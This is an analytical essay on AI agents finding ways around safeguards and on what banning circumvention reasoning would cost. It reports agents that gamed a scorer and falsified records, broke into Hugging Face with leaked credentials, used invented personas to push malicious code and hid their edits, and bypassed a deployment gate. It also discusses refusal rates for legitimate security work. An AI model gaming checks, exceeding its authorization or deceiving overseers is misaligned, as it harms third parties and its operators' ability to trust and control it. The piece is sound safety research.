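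Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how an agent concluded that its task was impossible and used a shared software service to ask other agents for help, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 joined the message board that grew out of this request. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

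Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate their flags without doing the tasks. They could apparently have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a second model would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. This check didn't exist, and the agents spent much of the next few days trying to defeat it.

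One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. It divided the work into several approaches, such as replacing the target program with an easier one, falsifying the record of the agents' actions and interfering with the grading. Another agent prepared a way to tamper with the scorer, but dropped the plan after estimating that it had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling the agent's own result. These agents represented a safeguard, proposed ways around it and compared their prospects, so they considered circumvention in all of the first four senses.

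This search led agents to attack Hugging Face, on the chance that its systems held clues about the scorer. On July 10, one agent found working login credentials exposed online. Early the next day, the same agent became the first to break in, and others then reproduced the intrusion and went further. About 700 agents took part before Hugging Face shut the last of them out on July 13.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer. It labeled this as the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records of earlier attempts as the main motive for roughly 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check the classifications closely, and they think the two motives often overlapped. OpenAI instead describes the agents as looking for solutions online. On either account, the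 agents were trying to pass without doing the task as instructed.

### What the agents wrote about permission

The transcripts show that many of the agents recognized their work as cheating, although an early article in Fortune (2026) suggested that they may not have. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and therefore not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

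Wijk and colleagues checked 10 to 30 transcripts for an agent that had concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task, and found none. These agents could recognize a violation and still commit it, like the model that told METR its reward hacking went against the user's wishes.

A few agents held back. One decided that another agent's uploads were malicious and stayed out of the attack. A second avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but went on using stolen credentials. A third proposed on the message board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the third agent complied. One agent had proposed the plan and another had filtered it out, though both were already working from a system that agents had broken into.

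The evidence for these individual cases is better than the evidence for how common they were. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They found that it made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

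### How one agent's idea reached hundreds

Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% soon joined in. The agent that started the board suggested looking for credentials, another found them and made the first successful intrusion, and a third reproduced it and posted instructions. Most of the others only had to decide whether to join an attack that other agents had already thought of and started. Of the 100 agents whose motives the researchers examined, 25 were acting on an assignment from another agent or dividing up work with others.

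A shared board makes rare ideas much more important, because an agent that has one can tell all the others. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a one in a thousand chance of proposing a certain bypass, at least one of them will propose it about 70% of the time. An engineer who tested the agents one at a time would find that 99.9% of them never thought of it.

The plan to use a message board also had precedents in training. In May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and began to add their own. At first, agents seem to have found this way to communicate while trying to do their tasks. OpenAI found that training then reinforced the use of improvised channels like this one, and it thinks the habit grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. The research model behind most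 of the attack had trained during this period, so by July it may have needed little search to arrive at the idea of a message board.

OpenAI found similar behavior in training tasks that had nothing to do with security. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website didn't let it set the time. It explored its environment, found that it could take control of the machine, and changed the time that way. Another agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. Both agents earned a reward. Over part of one training run, the model probed systems outside its task more and more often. Search can create a habit in this way, as when AlphaZero's training raises the prior on a move that proved useful in its search.

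The agents seldom started with a bypass. OpenAI found that they turned to forbidden methods more often as they worked longer, and that harder tasks could make them more likely to join the board. Similarly, coding models in controlled experiments tend to take shortcuts after honest attempts fail. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the same kind of task with the instructions and software its customers use, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. With this setup, the tendency to break into other systems could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. Whether an agent of a given ability chooses a bypass therefore depends heavily on its instructions. The result doesn't show whether the better-behaved agents still thought of breaking in.

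### Agents that may have thought they were in a test

The transcripts from OpenAI make it fairly clear that many agents knew they were doing something they shouldn't. It is less clear whether the agents at AISI knew. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in late July, in which seven models had to break into simulated networks. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet.

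| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the run lasted more than 30 hours, and the agent turned to real projects after failing to find a way into the simulated network.

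AISI told agents which networks were in and out of scope, but didn't tell them how they could use the public internet and didn't forbid social engineering. In several runs, it also mistakenly listed the intended entry route as out of scope, so an agent that read the instructions carefully would conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules. This mistake explains only part of the behavior, because agents also acted against real people in some runs where the instructions were correct.

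AISI can't say how far the agent realized that these people were real. The fact that it edited the messages doesn't settle the question. The agent evidently expected somebody to object, but an agent that believed it was playing a hacker in a simulation would also hide what it had done.

The same doubt applies to Anthropic's disclosure on July 30 that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A model in such an evaluation has instructions to attack something. If it mistook the organizations' systems for part of the exercise, the break-ins are poor evidence that it was looking for a way around a safeguard. If it knew the systems were real, the incident resembles the one at Hugging Face.

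In 112 of AISI's 122 runs, agents took no unsanctioned action, although they had an open internet connection and a difficult task. This is good evidence that capable agents don't always take an unsanctioned route when one is available. The other 10 runs are good evidence that agents can find such a route without anyone suggesting it, but they probably don't represent 10 independent discoveries. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and materials it left behind.

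### GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor

In September, AISI reported on a similar test in an offline simulation, where agents could deceive only simulated developers. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by corrupting software the target relies on. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the software was outside the task's scope. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) gives a rate of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

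The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026) also reports that Astra developed and tested an attack in 38.8% of runs. If every completed attack passed through that stage, Astra prepared an attack in about a tenth of runs without completing it. It may have failed in those runs or decided against the attack. Astra still occasionally carried out a full attack when AISI told it to concentrate on listed parts of the environment, which should have made the restriction easier to recognize.

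Astra looks much better in ordinary work. OpenAI reports that it stays within its authorized scope more reliably than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation based on OpenAI's internal coding tasks. Monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior 34 times in 54,218 tasks, or about once in 1,600, compared with 73 times for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra changed a deployment script to bypass a production safeguard, which is very close to switching off the review gate.

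Astra circumvented restrictions over four times as often as Sol in one setting and about half as often in another. Part of the difference could come from the models recognizing tests, which OpenAI names as a limitation of its results. But a security test also asks an agent to break into something, so the agent already has to think about defeating barriers. It then only has to switch from a permitted target to a forbidden one, while a programmer's assistant has to come up with the whole idea.

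OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and also fell short in how it reported its work to users. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and keep going when it met an obstacle, and during one task the model tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. This fits the pattern in which persistence leads an agent from honest attempts to forbidden ones, but a description of what the model did can't show whether it was looking for a way around its permissions.

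Agents have also crossed limits on tasks unrelated to hacking. s2pmag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra* reports that OpenAI acknowledged improper interactions with US government services, some of them while its agents were looking for public information. OpenAI said no private data had been stolen in the incidents it had examined. These agents may have come across a way in without looking for one.

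### Routes that agents considered and declined

Investigators study transcripts because something has gone wrong. Wijk and colleagues received transcripts from agents that had used the message board, not from a random sample of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. An agent that considered breaking out on the first day, decided against it and gave up on its task would not be in their data.

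AISI has a complete set of runs, but its published figures cover only the actions that agents took. Agents took an unsanctioned route in 10 of the 122 runs. If they considered one only in those 10 runs, they took every such route they thought of, and the other runs were safe only because the agents didn't think of one. If they considered one in 100 runs, they declined it in 90, and most of the safe runs depended on their judgment. The published figure would be 10 in 122 in either case. AISI could roughly count how often agents considered such routes by having people mark every place in the 122 transcripts where an agent raises one, whether or not it uses it. The count would miss routes that an agent rejected without writing anything.

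The Hugging Face transcripts contain some evidence about what agents didn't consider. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a person to what other agents were doing. They found between three and six, none of which went through with it. One noted that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Few agents may have considered alerting someone because it wouldn't have helped them pass. But many were willing to ruin their own chances of passing to help other agents, so passing wasn't their only goal.

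The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in falsifying their written reasoning, which also mattered to their goal because a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' chains of thought, so the models never learned to worry about who reads them. They also mention that the agents could have picked up the assumption that their reasoning would go unread from the ExploitGym paper. If training was the cause, it kept the agents from considering this one problem in an otherwise broad search for ways around a safeguard, which is what Ngo had asked Yudkowsky about in 2021.

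## What a planner loses when it may not reason about circumvention

If developers could stop a planner from reasoning about circumvention with little loss of usefulness, the remaining problem would mostly be engineering. But if a ban made planners much less useful, customers and competitors would press developers to permit the reasoning, and safety would depend on what planners did with it.

A planner banned from reasoning about circumvention loses only the difference in value between the best permitted plan it would find with that reasoning and the best one it finds without it. In the software example, Agents A and B both find the reviewed plan, so the ban makes no difference to the score. Switching off the gate is worth 9 points and the reviewed plan is worth 6, but that 3-point loss comes from the safeguard itself. Any agent that respects review gives up those points, including Agent A,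 which thinks of every bypass and filters it out.

Tests of shields support the same conclusion. Shielded agents earned more reward than comparison agents in a few small simulated worlds, but the shields' designers had already worked out how violations could happen. An agent can do without this reasoning if someone else has done it, which is harder to arrange when the agent works in places its designers have never seen.

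### Work that depends on imagining a breach

Suppose the deployment agent earns 1 point for each old file it deletes. It finds ten, but the review gate can't start without one of them. An agent that can work out which file the gate needs deletes the other nine and earns 9 points. An agent that may not think about how the gate could fail can delete all ten and disable the gate by accident, or keep them all and earn nothing. Engineers could give it a list of protected files, but the list would include only the files they knew to protect.

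Fault analysis needs the same reasoning. To find out how an unreviewed change went live, an engineer works backwards to the events that could have caused it. In the software example, either somebody switched off the gate or somebody relabeled the change. These possible causes are also the ways to bypass the gate, so an agent that may not list bypasses can't list the causes.

Security testers look for such causes before attackers do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's agents combined several flaws to escape from isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers. OpenAI used the results to patch software and tighten its network restrictions. Automated tools can find single flaws by feeding a program random inputs, but combining flaws into an escape usually requires planning.

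Suppose a company requires a second signature on payments over $10,000. A dishonest employee can avoid this by splitting $30,000 into four payments of $7,500. Somebody has to think of that trick to write a fraud detection rule that adds up payments to the same recipient. A program could learn the pattern from past cases without this reasoning, but it would tend to miss tricks that weren't in its data.

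Negotiation involves an opponent, though often no safeguard. A negotiator has to consider whether the other side is bluffing about a rival offer or plans to exploit the wording of the contract.

### Three grades of restriction

Developers could forbid more or less of this reasoning. Each restriction below includes the ones above it.

| The agent may not reason about | Work it loses |
|---|---|
| How its own safeguards could fail | Checking its plans for accidental breaches, and testing or repairing the systems that contain it |
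| How anyone's safeguards could fail | Security testing, fraud detection and most fault analysis for other people |
| Adversaries of any kind | Negotiation and most other strategy |

The last restriction, taken literally, would rule out chess. A ban on reasoning about anyone's safeguards would leave most engineering, science and office work unaffected, but would make the agent useless to a security team. The narrowest restriction would limit the agent least and is also the most important for keeping it under control, so developers would like to impose it without the other two.

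### Banning a topic and banning a method

Each of the three restrictions forbids a topic. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares argues that training an AI to avoid openly deceptive thoughts hardly affects its performance on its training tasks, whereas training it not to recombine useful patterns of thought in new ways is "crippling". He therefore expects a ban on a topic to do little harm to performance but to fail once the AI can restate the forbidden problem in other terms. To make the ban hold, developers would have to restrict the methods the AI uses to restate and solve problems, which it also needs for everything else.

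The AI in his laboratory story turned the problem of avoiding review into a graph. The software example can also be drawn as a graph, with three routes from "change written" to "change live" that have weights of 4, 1 and 2 points. A delivery company choosing between three roads could produce an identical graph. An inhibition applied only to the graph must either allow both searches or block both. If one such graph in 10,000 represented a bypass, blocking them all would stop 9,999 useful searches for each harmful one.

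Engineers could give the inhibition information about where each graph came from, but it would then have to track every translation the AI makes, including ones the AI has just invented. Soares also describes an extreme case in which the AI decides it isn't capable enough for a task and writes another AI to do it. The first AI might leave its own inhibitions out of the new system, and an inhibition against deceptive thoughts wouldn't recognize the omission as one. Developers could prevent this by forbidding the AI to write AI software, but many of them want it to write such software.

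Soares supports the word "crippling" with an argument but no measurements. The argument is strong against anyone who wants an AI that never thinks of a bypass in any form, but weaker against someone who only wants to stop the AI from carrying one out. The plan from the graph still had to be turned into real instructions to a laboratory, and developers could check those instructions without restricting how the AI thinks. By then, though, the AI would already have found its bypass, as agent A does.

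### What filtering removes

The drawbacks of removing knowledge are easier to measure. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deleted documents about dangerous biology from their training text, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of two filters deleted any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. The other sent suspicious documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which let about half of them back in. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

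The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with questions about facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. The researchers found no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension, and 53 school and professional subjects outside biology. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the kind of text the filter had removed, over ten times as many steps as existing methods applied after training could withstand.

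The filtered models still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. This weakness is more serious for planning than for biology. A deployment agent can see its gate's settings, instructions and error messages, and to bypass the gate it may only need to know that the gate has a switch. The general idea of a bypass is also hard to filter out, because words like "workaround" and "override" appear throughout ordinary programming text.

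Filtering out stories about agents disabling their safeguards might still make a model propose such plans less often, even if it could work them out when asked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists changes to the mix of training text among the reasons for Astra's better behavior, but doesn't report how much they contributed. The models in *Deep Ignorance* answered single questions and weren't trained to follow instructions, so their results provide little evidence about how filtering would affect an agent's ability to plan.

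O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. This comes closer to a ban on reasoning, because the models then failed to answer even when given the relevant passage. Circuit breaking also had only minor effects on the general tests, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon undid it. No combination of defenses worked when the researchers both retrained a model on dangerous biology and gave it a passage with the answer.

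Developers keep training their agents for new work, so they would have to check repeatedly that such a ban still held. Circuit breaking also learns what to scramble from examples of harmful text, which a graph of nodes and weights needn't resemble. O'Brien and colleagues think existing unlearning methods are prone to major side effects and hard to evaluate, so losses with other methods or topics may be larger than the small ones they measured.

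### What refusals cost

Users face a different restriction when a model refuses to help them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or combining flaws into an attack. Daybreak is OpenAI's program for approved security professionals. Its Blue tier removes the outer safeguards that screen requests, and its Red tier gives access to models specially trained in security.

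| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards changed the result by only half a percentage point, so Sol's own training must account for nearly all the refusals. The test contains only the kinds of request OpenAI is most reluctant to allow, so the 1.5% greatly understates how useful Sol is for security work in general. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders, whose work includes reviewing code and responding to attacks.

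Sol still had the ability it refused to use. On a benchmark where models turn a flaw in a browser component into a full exploit, Sol with Blue access beat GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard turn limit. This fits the easy half of Soares's claim, since training had made Sol refuse nearly all of these requests without making it bad at the work. It also means that frequent refusals are not evidence that a model can't reason about circumvention.

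### Astra's tiers of access

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra was the first model it rated Critical in cybersecurity, meaning it can, with suitable tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews and patches code but refuses to write working exploits that prove a flaw is real. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers with full access included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI makes the model refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky.

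OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden security requests in tests designed to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for Sol. The company also warned that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to security. However, OpenAI found that Astra refused fewer harmless requests than Sol while handling unsafe ones better. Some of the legitimate work lost to refusals is therefore lost because of poor judgment about which requests are harmful, and better training can reduce that loss.

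The rest comes from requests that are dangerous from one person and useful from another. Security researchers have complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. In November, OpenAI gave more Blue customers early access to Astra and released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorized security research, to selected Red customers. One would expect such pressure if a ban on reasoning about circumvention hindered useful work. However, OpenAI had said before Astra's release that it would widen access, so the complaints may not have caused the change.

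Restricting an ability by user lets a company sell it to some customers and withhold it from others, but the planner still has it. Even the public version of Astra has to work out what an attacker could do with a flaw in order to patch it. The restriction is also aimed at stopping people who would misuse the model. OpenAI uses separate training and monitoring to address the danger that Astra will take unauthorized actions on its own.

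### Whether an agent can ignore only its own safeguards

The best evidence that an agent can attack other people's safeguards without attacking its own comes from tests of whether it breaks into systems that are off limits. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, describes a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The model gets a difficult assignment in an environment where the supporting services are easy to break into but off limits. GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of these services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, and in no runs when the prompt included safety instructions. It scored 48.5% on the permitted targets of ExploitGym, while its predecessor scored 32.1%.

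In a similar test, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks honestly. Training can therefore make a model much less likely to attack the systems around it, even as the model gets better at attacking other systems.

These tests count attempts, so a model that considered breaking in but decided against it would pass. The tests may also resemble the models' training. According to the Vanguard USA's report, GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. After Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable across settings. Astra's unrequested attacks in AISI's simulation are a good reason to take that caution seriously.

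Another of OpenAI's tests poses a harder problem for a ban on thinking about circumvention. It involves auto-review, an automated gate that checks actions requiring extra permissions before an agent can take them. The test starts just after auto-review has rejected a command. The model passes if it stops or finds a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a weakness in how the gate is set up. Astra never tried to get around auto-review.

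To find a safer alternative, a model often has to work out why the gate rejected its first command. It needs much of the same information to find an equally dangerous version that gets through. If developers banned all reasoning about the gate, the model could do little but stop or guess after each rejection.

An agent that may reason about any gate except its own must also be able to tell which gate is its own. Suppose somebody asks the deployment agent to test another company's review gate, which runs the same software as the agent's own gate. If the agent finds a flaw, it knows how to bypass both gates, yet it has broken no rule because it never thought about its own safeguard. To prevent this, developers would have to forbid work on any system similar enough to the agent's own, which would rule out many systems because common software is similar everywhere. Companies also want agents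 to test the systems that contain them, as OpenAI did when its agents escaped from isolated environments.

It looks much easier to separately restrict how an agent uses such knowledge than to restrict whether it has it. An agent could find the flaw in the other company's gate, report it, and have no reason to exploit it at home. Safety would then depend on the agent's goals or on a check of its actions, and no longer on its never having thought of the bypass.

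### The case for narrow systems

Developers may not need one system that does everything. Most translation, scheduling, bookkeeping and scientific design doesn't require planning an attack. A company could build planners for this work that can take few actions and know little about security, and leave adversarial work to a few closely guarded specialists. A separate program could check the planners' proposals for accidental breaches. *Deep Ignorance* offers some support, since its models lost knowledge of a dangerous subject but remained about as good at everything else the researchers tested.

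Soares's story counts against this view because the AI in it isn't given an adversarial task and still finds a way around review. If hard engineering problems require general troubleshooting methods, a system limited to a narrow subject may still be able to find bypasses. A chess program avoids this difficulty because everything that matters to its task is on the board, whereas laboratory work involves suppliers, inspectors and delays, any of which can become an obstacle.

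Current models also don't become narrow without effort. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found that Astra, a general model, was broadly comparable to the specialist GPT-6 Cyber, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks. But OpenAI wanted Astra to be good at security, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a developer tried to leave that ability out.

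### Measuring the loss

The cost of a restriction depends on how much work it affects and how badly. If a share wᵢ of the work people want is of type i, and the restriction lowers the value of that work from Vᵢ to Vᵢ′, the total loss is

Σ wᵢ(Vᵢ − Vᵢ′).

Suppose that 3% of a planner's work is security work that requires reasoning about circumvention, that all work is equally valuable, and that the restriction removes 95% of the value of the security work. If the other 97% of the work loses only 1% of its value, the total loss is 2.85% + 0.97%, or about 4%. If it loses 20%, the total loss is about 22%. Even losing all the security work would matter less than a moderate loss everywhere else, so the side effects on ordinary work are the most important thing to measure.

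Researchers could train several copies of one model, each with a stricter ban than the last on reasoning about its own safeguards. They would first test whether each ban held by asking the copy about its review gate directly, as an abstract graph problem, and as a question about another company's gate. Then they would give each copy long engineering tasks that can be solved honestly but include unexpected obstacles, and count any accidental breach as a failure. A breach that the model could have foreseen would count against the ban.

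Soares's view predicts that the copies with weak bans would do well on the engineering but still solve the graph problem, and that engineering performance would fall steeply once the ban covered the graph too. If narrow systems are enough, at least one copy should fail all three versions of the gate problem and still do the engineering about as well as the unrestricted model.
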